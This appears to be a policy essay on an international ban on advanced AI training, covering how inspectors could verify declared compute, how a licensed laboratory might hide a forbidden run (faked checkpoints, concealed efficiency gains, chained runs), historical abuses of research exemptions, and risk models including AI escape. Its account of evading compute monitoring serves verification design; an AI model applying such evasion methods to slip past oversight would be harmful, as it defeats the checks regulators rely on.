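Suppose a licensed laboratory has 1,000 H100s and declares 30 training runs in a year, each at the permitted limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At half the chips' peak speed, these runs would take about 350 days. The director also wants to train a forbidden model and hide it among the declared runs. Training it would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3 and a tenth of the year's declared computation.

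One way is to fake a tenth of the declared work and use the chips for the forbidden model instead. Suppose the laboratory must save a checkpoint after every 10²² FLOP. The year's work then consists of 3,000 segments, of which 300 are fake. If inspectors re-run each segment with probability *s*, and re-running a fake always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one of *k* fakes is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

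To catch the laboratory with probability *P*, they must therefore re-run a share *s* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*k*) of the work.

| Hidden computation | Fake segments | Share to re-run for a 90% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (three times the ceiling) | 300 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (about GPT-3's scale) | 30 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 3 × 10²² FLOP (enough to need approval) | 3 | 54% | 63% | 78% |

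Ten H100s working for a year could re-run 1% of the work, which is enough to catch the large run with 95% probability. Catching the smallest would take about 600 H100s. Sampling therefore works well against a laboratory trying to build something far beyond its licence, but poorly against small unapproved experiments.

The calculation depends on two conditions. The laboratory must hand over fingerprints of all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the inspectors will choose, or it could do only those segments honestly. Re-running must also expose every fake. Baker and colleagues describe a trick in which the training code just loads finished weights hidden in the data. Re-running that code gives the same result, so inspectors would also have to examine the code itself. If half the fakes passed the test, inspectors would need to re-run about 2% of the work to catch the large run.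 At that same pass rate, if there were only three fakes, re-running everything would give an 87.5% chance of catching at least one.

Correctly reported work may also fail the test occasionally, because chips can produce slightly different results each time they repeat a calculation. If one correctly reported segment in 1,000 failed to match, re-running 285 of them would give a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. A mismatch should therefore lead to another test before anyone accuses the laboratory. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest steps that begin with a request for clarification and could end with a pause or partial penalties.

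A more skilful laboratory would do all the declared work honestly but faster than it admits. If its engineers secretly raised the chips' efficiency from 50% to 55% of peak speed, they would finish the 30 runs in about 318 days, leaving 32 days, enough to complete the forbidden run. Inspectors who re-ran samples of the declared work would find nothing wrong, and power sensors would show chips busy with training, as expected.

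To catch hidden work, inspectors would have to know how long the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues would divide the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and the best efficiency anyone could plausibly achieve, then ask about any hours left over. That efficiency is hard to estimate because it varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job. If the estimate is too low, the laboratory can hide work in the extra time allowed, and if it is too high, an honest but slow laboratory would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help slow operators become more efficient, which would bring their running times closer to the estimate.

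The easiest way to cheat would be to declare three genuine runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but start the second and third from the weights that the previous run produced. Each run would be within the limit and pass the re-run test, but together they would produce a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This would break the MIRI draft's limit on further training of a finished model, but inspectors looking at each run separately might miss it. They can easily prevent this by choosing the random numbers from which each new model starts and comparing its first checkpoint with them.

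All these checks are weakest for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that a laboratory studying autonomous AI would probably use most. In reinforcement learning, the model often generates its own training data as it acts. Baker and colleagues consider randomising the order of the training data one of the best defences against fakes, but inspectors can't do this with data that doesn't exist yet. The laboratory would have to record everything its agents did and saw, and inspectors would need to check that the records were genuine.

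### What inspectors take home

Any inspector could also leak a facility's methods. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would read the code for each monitored run, but that code could use only approved methods, most of which their governments would already know. A licensed laboratory would be allowed to try new methods, and an inspector who understood the code could take them home without copying a file. The draft's rule against removing storage devices or data wouldn't prevent this.

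The technical body would pass on everything it received, so a method discovered in a European laboratory would reach the American and Chinese governments even if their inspectors had never visited. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information. A similar rule would make sense here, though it wouldn't stop an official whose own government had asked for the information.

Re-running samples also increases the risk of theft, because the laboratory has to keep its checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the 3,000 checkpoints in the example would take up about 600 terabytes. Many would be half-trained, but a thief would have far more copies to choose from. The laboratory should keep the checkpoints encrypted and delete them once the inspectors have finished.

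The monitoring equipment could also be used to spy on the laboratory. A sensor that measures a chip's current in fine detail might pick up the same signals that a Level 5 facility's shielded cabinets are meant to contain. Baker and colleagues propose that all sides agree on one simple, public design, keep the devices disconnected from outside networks and take apart a random sample of them. Inspectors would read the measurements on site, under supervision.

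Baker and colleagues suggest re-running work on a small cluster that each side secures against the other. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they can trust the results. The laboratory guards the outside of the room and controls what leaves it, so it can safely let its code and weights in. Ideally, only a short verdict comes out, because even 3,000 yes-or-no answers amount to 375 bytes, enough to smuggle out a few lines of code. Reporting only the number of failed segments would leave almost no room for that.

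People would still have to read the code to find hidden tricks. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI model could do some of this inside the sealed room and report only what looks suspicious. Fewer people would then learn the laboratory's methods. But a model related to the systems under study might share their faults or overlook them. It would be safer to use an older model that both sides had tested, and to have a few cleared inspectors check a random sample of its work.

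## Have research exemptions been used to hide forbidden programmes?

Treaties on biological weapons, whaling and nuclear technology permit some of what they restrict if the purpose is research or peaceful use, and a few governments have taken advantage of this. Purpose is hard to verify under these treaties, and the same is true of AI research. Inspectors can count chips and repeat training runs, but their measurements don't show why a laboratory wanted a result.

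### The peaceful-purposes clause

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccines count as prophylactic, and masks and germ detectors count as protective. Because the rule depends on purpose rather than a list of germs, it also covers organisms nobody had thought of in 1972, but the same flask of anthrax can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another.

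The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limits on quantities and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention caps each member's stock of the most dangerous chemicals at one tonne and sends inspectors to the small facility that makes them. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) point out in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that a cap would help less with germs, because they grow quickly from small samples. Bacteria that divide every half hour could in principle grow from a gram to a tonne in ten hours, because 20 doublings multiply their mass about a million times.

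The second paragraph of the same article bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. It has no exception for protective work, and the lack of one became important in the American case.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it never complied with it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet programme back to 1928. A secret edict of 1971 gave high priority to military uses of genetic engineering and ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. In 1974 a second edict promoted the same techniques in medicine, farming and industry. The country already had a large industry that made drugs and protein from microbes, so it seemed plausible that a civilian agency would buy fermenters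 and hire microbiologists. But Biopreparat answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff.

According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the defence ministry had five microbiological facilities, and nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture.

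Even senior scientists were not told everything. In the mid-1970s the authorities offered Vladimir Pasechnik his own institute in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget and 400 staff. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the institute was nominally developing vaccines and ways to protect crops, and he realised its real purpose only once it was running. The Spectator (1993) reports that he learned the work broke a treaty only after he defected.

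Western governments had suspected a weapons programme since the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they badly underestimated its size. Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that follows weapons policy, he described an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

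Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet documents to show how officials continued to conceal their biological weapons programme. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the foreign ministry gave way. The British and American ambassadors protested formally that May. A day later a Politburo member sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister's script for a meeting with his American counterpart still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

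Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme that broke the Biological Weapons Convention. That September Russia promised to let British and American visitors into its facilities, but the military institutes stayed closed. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the convention allows.

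While the programme was running, the clause mostly helped to hide it. Fermenters, anthrax cultures and teams of geneticists were all lawful, so an outsider who saw one of them learned little. Russia used the clause as a legal defence only afterwards. A stricter ban without inspections would probably have failed too, because a government that could hide dozens of institutes under one treaty could have hidden them under another. Visits might have done more. The first British and American visitors arrived in January 1991, after a long negotiation, and still left more suspicious than when they came.

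Soviet scientists also had to attend briefings at which the secret police told them that the United States had kept its own biological weapons programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012), a review of the fullest account of the Soviet programme, raises the possibility that American deception contributed to this suspicion. When nobody can check whether a ban is being followed, countries can cheat more easily and can more easily come to believe that others are cheating.

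### Three American projects

In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects, all of which officials described as defence against germ weapons.

The CIA began Clear Vision in 1997 to study how hostile countries might spread germs. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) reports that the agency feared a small Soviet-designed bomb was for sale and built a copy after failing to buy one. A contractor in Ohio then tested how well the copy dispersed its contents in different atmospheric conditions.

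In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency spent $1.6 million building a small germ factory in the Nevada desert, using only equipment that anyone could buy. Its staff made harmless substitutes for anthrax. The aim was to test whether the purchases would leave a pattern that could expose a terrorist doing the same thing, and the staff found none.

Project Jefferson included a plan to make a more potent strain of anthrax, similar to one Soviet scientists had created, and test the American military's vaccine against it. The United States had first asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. The Pentagon approved the plan in October 2001.

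Officials defended the projects by pointing to their intent. The bomb had no fuse and lacked other parts it needed to work, the factory never made a real weapon agent, and the anthrax was meant to test a vaccine. CIA lawyers accepted the arguments for the bomb and the factory, though some disagreed about the bomb. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the official reading of the convention a "gross misrepresentation".

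The plan to test a vaccine is the easiest of the three to defend, because it fits the word "prophylactic" almost exactly. Bacchus is also defensible, since it made no dangerous germs. The bomb is much harder to justify, because the paragraph that covers it has no exception for protective work. Officials had to argue that a device copied from a weapon was not designed for hostile use. The United States would surely have rejected the same argument from the Soviet Union about a copy of an American bomb.

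Secrecy did as much harm as the work itself. The convention's yearly declarations are supposed to include defensive research, and the United States usually gave more detail than most countries. In 1998 it listed 18 facilities and 1,063 staff, but it never declared these projects or the Nevada site. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001), a journal on chemical and biological weapons, argued that routinely declaring such work would generally reassure other states, but that the same facts do damage when they leak to the press.

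Six weeks before the story appeared, the United States rejected a draft protocol to create an inspectorate for the convention. Inspectors would have made up to 120 randomly chosen visits a year, with no more than seven in any country. A Pentagon spokeswoman said that the secrecy of the projects had "absolutely not" influenced the decision, though she complained that the protocol would make defensive work very hard. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reports that several American agencies had resisted the monitoring measures because the purpose of some of their work was ambiguous.

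Few governments protested in public. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, thought marginal violations rarely become big issues unless somebody has another reason to raise them. He was largely right, but Iran and Russia took the opportunity to deny any interest in such weapons. A European official worried that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own programmes as defence.

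Vague rules also help false accusers. In 2022 Russia complained to the UN Security Council about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* covers the dispute in detail. Regular inspections before the war would have given Ukraine a much better answer than a denial.

Scientists can study some threats without building anything. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes how scientists at Los Alamos used computers to simulate smallpox attacks on model cities, which helped officials compare mass vaccination with vaccinating only the people most at risk. A simulation could not have shown whether the existing vaccine worked against a new strain, so some real experiments are still needed.

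### Japan's research whales

The whaling case is unusual because an international court examined whether a programme really was research. The 1946 whaling convention lets any member issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits it thinks fit. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty's governing body, voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season.

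The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005, before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing it, Japan replaced it with a larger one that aimed to kill 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Japan sold the meat, which the convention allows.

Australia sued Japan in 2010. According to *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, the court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. It refused to define science or to judge whether the aims were important. It also set aside the private motives of officials, who may have more than one.

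ASIL's *Australia v. Japan* explains that Japan argued the court had no power to judge its permits. The judges replied that whether whaling is for research cannot depend only on the view of the government that issues the permit. They examined the scale of the killing, how Japan chose its sample sizes, how many whales it actually caught, and the programme's time frame, scientific output and cooperation with other researchers.

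The catch figures were the strongest evidence against Japan's case. Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, without changing its target of 850. It took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet said it could still get meaningful results. In a simple random sample, uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an estimate from 103 whales is nearly three times as uncertain as one from 850 (√(850/103) ≈ 2.9). Either the smaller catch was too small to meet the research aims, or the target was much larger than the research needed.

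Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers after killing about 3,600 minke whales. Both used whales from a feasibility study, and neither dealt with the programme's stated aims. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with non-lethal methods. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* lists several such methods that Australia had helped develop, including satellite tags and small skin samples.

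The court found, by twelve votes to four, that the programme involved activities that could broadly be called research, but that the permits were not "for purposes of" research. It ordered Japan to revoke them. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for scientific review. The commission's scientists could comment on the plan but not reject it.

On the day of the ruling, Japan said it would comply (UK Human Rights Blog, *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program*, 2014). It killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it barred the court from hearing future disputes about its use of marine life, and that winter it began a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed commercial whaling in its own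 waters.

The judgment therefore stopped one programme, but about 27 years after the first permits, by which time more than 10,000 whales had been killed. Japan used the exemption openly, and for most of that time nobody had the authority to order it to stop.

### India's peaceful explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but Canada had no right to send inspectors. The reactor started in 1960 and was used for ordinary research for years. It also produced plutonium, which India extracted from the used fuel in its own plant.

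On 18 May 1974 India used some of that plutonium to set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear blasts to dig craters and extract gas. Canada had already warned India that it would regard any explosion as a breach, but the original agreement did not define "peaceful". In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said that the device had been a bomb.

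Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines require buyers to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, whatever they call it. This was a clear improvement on requiring only "peaceful" use, but it came too late to affect India, which kept the reactor running until 2010.

### Exemptions that held

Research exemptions have a better record than a list of scandals would suggest. The Montreal Protocol, for example, still allows small amounts of ozone-destroying chemicals for laboratory work. Suppliers must sell these in small containers at high purity, governments report the totals each year, and members remove a use from the list when a substitute appears. When scientists noticed in 2018 that somebody was making a banned gas again, the evidence pointed to foam manufacturers in eastern China, not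 laboratories.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent but lets armies supply staff and equipment for research. Any of its consultative members may inspect any station at any time. No inspector has reported a military base disguised as a research station, although analysts have raised concerns about satellite antennas that armed forces could also use.

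These exemptions held partly because there was little to gain from abusing them. A small cylinder of laboratory gas is worth little money, and Antarctica has limited military value. Autonomous AI would be worth far more to a cheat, so these cases offer only modest reassurance.

The smallpox stocks are a closer comparison. Nobody has shown that either official repository supplied a weapons programme. But according to Zilinskas, the Soviet programme turned the smallpox virus into a weapon while Moscow was one of the trusted custodians. International supervision covered the declared laboratory, and the weapons work went on elsewhere.

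| Exemption | Who judged the purpose | Limit on amounts | Could outsiders look? | How abuse came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ research | The Soviet government | None | Not until 1991 | Mainly defectors | An admission, later withdrawn |
| US biodefence projects | The government's own lawyers | None | No | Press reports; whether it was abuse is disputed | Little public protest |
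| Japan's Antarctic whaling | Japan, until the court ruled | Chosen by Japan | Yes, plans and catches were public | It was never hidden | A new programme, then withdrawal from the treaty |
| India's reactor | India | None | Canada had no right to inspect | The explosion | Canada ended cooperation; exporters tightened their rules |
| Laboratory use of ozone-destroying chemicals | Treaty members jointly | Small containers | Yearly reports | No known abuse | Members remove uses that have substitutes |
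| Armies supporting Antarctic research | Each government, subject to inspection | None | At any time | No known abuse | The treaty still stands |
| Official smallpox stocks | Both hosts, under WHO supervision | Two sites | Regular inspections | No known abuse of the stocks themselves | Members keep postponing their destruction |

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and the absence of known abuse is weak evidence that none occurred. In 1978 an honest observer would have reported no known abuse in the Soviet Union's germ research, even though the country had a secret biological weapons programme.

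### Tests a licence could borrow

The court's method transfers well to AI because reviewers can examine a programme's design without having to establish anyone's motives. Suppose a licensed laboratory asks for 20 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, to learn whether larger models deceive their testers more often. Reviewers would first ask whether runs a tenth of that size could answer the question, and whether the laboratory had tried them. They would then ask why it needed 20 runs. Going from five runs to 20 roughly halves the uncertainty of an average, which may or may not justify training another 15 powerful models.

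If a laboratory completed only five runs in the first year and said its results were sound, the next permit should be for five. Japan's whaling permits kept the same targets year after year while the catches fell. Each permit should also have an end date and intermediate goals, because the judges criticised Japan's programme for having no fixed end.

The results of research whaling can be judged by counting papers, but an AI laboratory's would be harder to judge because it would have to keep some of its best findings secret. The cleared reviewers who read the full results could report each year whether the work had answered the question that justified it.

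In the Antarctic whaling case, the International Court of Justice accepted that Japan could sell meat from whales killed for research, but not that it could kill more whales than the research needed in order to fund it. A laboratory like MAGIC that sold its products would have a similar incentive, on a much larger scale, to build more or larger models than its research needed. Reviewers should therefore set the number and size of its models without considering the revenue they might bring in.

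The body that applies these tests must be able to refuse a permit before work starts. Japan's critics had to wait for a lawsuit, and if a model were trained during a four-year court case, the ruling could not undo the training.

Some things should be off limits even for research. The Biological Weapons Convention's paragraph on weapons was intended to set such a limit, and nuclear exporters' rules made one explicit after 1974. An AI licence could forbid the laboratory to connect its models to weapons or military command systems, whatever the stated reason. The laboratory should declare borderline experiments to all members, even if the methods stay secret. The Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to learn that his work was illegal, so every employee should also receive the text of the ban and the licence.

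These tests apply only to the programme that a government shows its reviewers, so they would not have found Biopreparat. They also work only if research and the forbidden activity look different on close inspection. In whaling they did, because a scientist doesn't need 850 carcasses a year to support two papers. In AI they may not, because an honest, well-designed experiment on dangerous agents could also teach the host country how to build them.

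A facility's purpose can also change after it receives a licence. India used its reactor for ordinary research for years before using plutonium from it in a bomb. Reviewers should therefore estimate the host's breakout time, counting the laboratory's chips, staff and results, and refuse any permit that would make that time too short, even if the research is sincere.

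## Would licensed facilities strengthen the ban or weaken it?

Even a licensed facility that never broke its rules would affect how long the ban lasted. It might give governments a reason to stay in the ban, or the means and an excuse to leave. Nobody can measure either effect before a ban exists, so both sides are guessing how governments would behave and how quickly the research would progress.

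### The case for a lawful outlet

A government that honours the ban gives up the chance to be first with a very valuable technology, and it can't be sure that its rivals are honouring the ban too. A shared laboratory would reduce what it gives up. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that countries with no hope of winning a race could share in the benefits and influence how AI develops. Many of these countries can't restrain large foreign technology companies on their own.

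This argument works less well for a government that wants a military advantage over its neighbours, because its neighbours would share the results.

A laboratory would also keep experts employed in the open. Scher and colleagues think probably only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so a laboratory with 300 research posts might employ most of them. Anyone running a secret programme would most want to recruit these people, and inspectors could track them far more easily in one building.

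The most important argument for an exemption is that research would produce the evidence needed to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers could build part of that record on small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied mostly on theory and small experiments. Supporters of an exemption worry that a strict ban would put the field back in that position. This worry is somewhat exaggerated because the MIRI draft would leave existing models available, but it would become more serious if researchers were still studying models from 2025 after 20 years.

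Finally, rival governments would get a shared view of what AI can do. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders having to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders who overestimated a rival's secret project might abandon a ban that was working. A shared laboratory could try the methods a cheat would probably use and report how far they get. The report would reassure everyone if the methods worked badly, but if they worked well, it would show every potential cheat that the effort was worthwhile.

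### The threshold dilemma

The main objection to an exemption is that it is hard to justify wherever governments set the ceiling for everyone else. If they set it so low that they are sure a training run somewhat above it would be harmless, any country with an important project, such as a cancer model or a defence system, would want to exceed it and would ask why only the laboratory may. If they set it so high that nobody can rule out a catastrophe above it, a run above the ceiling would be dangerous in the laboratory too, since an AI that escapes human control does the same damage whoever trained it.

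Scher and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A laboratory exempt from the ban would not know either.

A ban with no exceptions is easy to explain. Once it has an exception for a responsible group, every government can argue that it is responsible too.

However, the dilemma assumes that the danger depends only on the scale of training, when it also depends on what the system can reach. A model that could help criminals attack hospitals would be dangerous on the open market, but much less so on isolated machines used by 20 vetted scientists. Some systems are probably safe only in a sealed building, and a licensed facility makes sense for those. The dilemma is much harder to answer for superintelligence, because nobody could be confident that any building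 would hold it. It is therefore a better argument against MAGIC's later stages than against the joint laboratory in Bilge's draft treaty, which has an upper limit on what it may train.

Nobody knows exactly which systems a building can contain, even with an upper limit, and the same limit would allow more capable systems as methods improved. In Bilge's draft, the laboratory's largest run is 250 times the size of its smallest. If methods improved threefold each year, the smallest run would match today's largest after about five years. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the computation needed to match an existing model may be falling as much as 60-fold a year, which would shorten that to about 16 months.

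### How an exemption could wear the ban down

Scher and colleagues considered whether their agreement should get rid of AI chips. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires. They decided to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI, and accepted a shorter breakout time.

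A licensed facility would shorten breakout time further by keeping a team in practice. Ten years into a ban without exceptions, hardly anyone would have trained a large model recently. If there were a licensed facility, a few hundred people might have done so that month, and if one of their governments left the ban, it could call its own citizens home.

The laboratory might also create a model that the ban's inspectors are not prepared to look for. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because their controls focus on training. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would also have to control how people use computers, which would require more invasive inspections. A laboratory that studies dangerous agents might train such a model on purpose. If the model's weights leaked, inspectors who had spent years looking for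 large training runs would have to search for anyone running it.

Unequal rights to study autonomous AI could cause resentment, as the privileges of the five nuclear powers have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India has always refused to join that treaty, calling it discriminatory. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, partly out of frustration with slow disarmament. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties by the usual count, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so countries have tolerated much inequality. An AI laboratory that took scientists from every member would treat countries more equally than the nuclear treaty does, although its host would still learn more than a country with one scientist there.

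The range of permitted work would probably widen too. Barnett and Scher expect this and welcome it, provided that people understand AI systems better each time it widens. Governments might also widen it because they wanted the products, and the voting rules could make that easy. In the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the council has 15 members, and exempting a run above the ceiling takes a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. Raising the ceiling for everyone apparently takes only a majority of the members voting, at a meeting of at least ten, so six votes could be enough. Loosening the ban worldwide would then be easier than exempting one laboratory. The later version by Scher and colleagues avoids this by requiring the United States and China to agree to any exemption or increase in the ceiling.

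### Who supports an exemption

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues made the clearest case for an exclusive facility. They wanted "careful stewardship" of advanced AI rather than an absolute prohibition, but they presented their proposed facility, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), as only one possible scenario.

One of them, Andrea Miotti, runs the campaign group ControlAI, whose 2026 position does not include such a laboratory. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the group by Leahy and Alfour, calls for international agreements that prohibit superintelligence and regulate its "precursors", including chips and current AI systems. The agreements would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so that no country had to stop alone. Violators would face sanctions, and other countries could ultimately act in self-defence.

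Leahy and Alfour don't mention MAGIC or any other exempt facility. ControlAI may not have rejected the idea, since their essay is mainly about why the United States should neither ban new data centres nor deregulate AI. Supervised laboratories could also study precursors without an exemption from a ban on superintelligence. But ControlAI's public case for a ban no longer depends on having somewhere to build advanced AI safely.

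MIRI has always been more cautious about an exemption. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher left open what conditions would safely allow a highly secure, monitored project to build artificial general intelligence during a worldwide moratorium, and how several countries could keep such a project democratic. They also mentioned that humanity might run a slow, careful international project during a long moratorium, but thought most decisions about that period could wait.

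In November 2025 Scher and colleagues placed such a project at the end of the ban, as one possible condition for lifting it. MIRI's May 2026 summary of their agreement has the same thresholds and the same narrow exemptions for safety and medicine. The agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July, and none of the posts that MIRI's governance team had listed by 9 September announced a new position on exemptions, so the question from 2025 still seems open.

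Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the least sympathetic to a facility that builds advanced AI. The draft treaty on their book's website forbids its members to develop superintelligence "by any means". On a natural reading, the exemptions its council may grant could not cover a project to build superintelligence. The draft does provide for safety research, through voluntary contributions from members towards alignment research and places to test AI, but not for a laboratory with a general right to do banned work.

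### Does the research have to shorten the ban?

A simple model helps clarify what the two sides disagree about, though its inputs are illustrative because nobody has the data to estimate them. Suppose a ban without exceptions has a 2% chance of failing each year because a government cheats or leaves, and scientists need 30 years to learn how to end it safely. The chance that it fails before then is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

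A licensed facility might halve the yearly chance of defection to 1% but add a 1% yearly chance of an escape serious enough to destroy the ban. In that case, if its research ends the ban after 20 years, the chance of failure is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99)²⁰, or about 33%. If the ban still lasts 30 years, the chance is about 45%, the same as without the facility. Under these assumptions, the entire benefit comes from ending the ban sooner.

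| Scenario | Yearly chance of defection | Yearly chance of a serious escape | Chance of failure in 20 years | Chance of failure in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facility | 2% | None | 33% | 45% |
| Facility halves defection | 1% | 1% | 33% | 45% |
| The same, with a much safer laboratory | 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 28% |
| The same, with a less safe laboratory | 1% | 2% | 45% | 60% |
| Facility causes resentment | 3% | 1% | 56% | 70% |

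The third row is the best case for a facility. If escapes were that rare, the facility would help even if its research led nowhere, because governments would have less reason to cheat. The known record of level 4 biological laboratories suggests a similar escape rate, but it covers viruses, not AI, and many escapes may have gone unreported. In the last row, the facility makes governments more likely to defect, which weakens the ban even if the research saves ten years.

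The result is very sensitive to the chance of an escape. With an escape rate of 1.5% a year and defection still falling to 1%, the chance of failure is about 40% if the research cuts the ban from 30 years to 20, and about 53% if it doesn't. The facility then lowers the overall chance of failure only if the research has at least a 56% chance of saving the ten years. At an escape rate of 2%, the research would have to be almost certain to succeed for the facility to break even.

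Nobody knows whether the research would save any time. Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for confidently solving the known safety problems. A licensed facility would let researchers test their ideas on stronger systems, but it might not help them find better ideas.

A ban may also have to last for reasons unrelated to alignment. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want at least several years to deal with problems such as unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power. If that took 30 years, solving alignment in 20 would not end the ban any sooner. This is a strong reason to doubt the most optimistic case for a facility, because its scientists could do little about unemployment.

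The model also leaves out the chance of ending the ban by mistake. Suppose a decision to lift the ban after 30 years would certainly be right, but a decision after 20 years, based on the facility's research, had an 18% chance of being wrong. The facility would then have no advantage. With a 67% chance that the ban survives that long and an 82% chance that the decision is right, the chance of both is about 55%, the same as the chance that a ban without a facility survives for 30 years.

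However, the model assumes a constant yearly risk of defection. That risk would probably rise as better methods brought dangerous training within reach of more countries. The last ten years of a 30-year ban would then be the riskiest, and avoiding them would be worth more than in the model.

### Rules that might change the answer

The agreement by Scher and colleagues would have no end date, with a review conference every three years. A facility's licence should have an end date even if the ban doesn't, because a laboratory that isn't shortening the ban may only be adding risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an escape is 2% and the research makes no progress. If the laboratory runs for all 30 years, the ban has a 60% chance of failing. If the licence expires after ten years and the yearly chance of defection then returns to 2%, the chance of failure is about 51%. That is still worse than never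 opening the laboratory, but closing it avoids more than half of the added risk.

An expiry date would also tempt scientists to exaggerate their progress when renewal was due. The council could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on what the laboratory should have tested by then, and by counting a well-run experiment as progress even if it fails.

After a serious incident, the laboratory should close automatically and reopen only by a vote, so that the host's allies can't block the closure. This rule can prevent a second escape, as it might have done at the Beijing institute that had repeated SARS infections in 2004.

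The rule could close the laboratory only when an AI system or its weights got past the outer barrier, or when managers had concealed a smaller failure. If staff promptly reported a smaller failure, only the experiment concerned would stop, so they would have less reason to hide accidents. A rival government might try to cause an incident to get the laboratory closed, so inspectors would have to investigate quickly and publish the cause as far as secrecy allowed.

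Joint ownership would make it harder for a government that left the agreement to take the laboratory with it. Scher and colleagues discuss several ways to discourage withdrawal from their agreement. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also put important equipment in a third country, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Their draft agreement includes none of these measures. They would be easier to apply to one laboratory with a thousand chips than to millions of chips around the world, although the hardware for the switches and approvals is still at the research stage.

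The rules for withdrawal may matter most. Under the agreement, a country must give 12 months' notice and explain that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find an earlier treaty that goes this far. After leaving, a country could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

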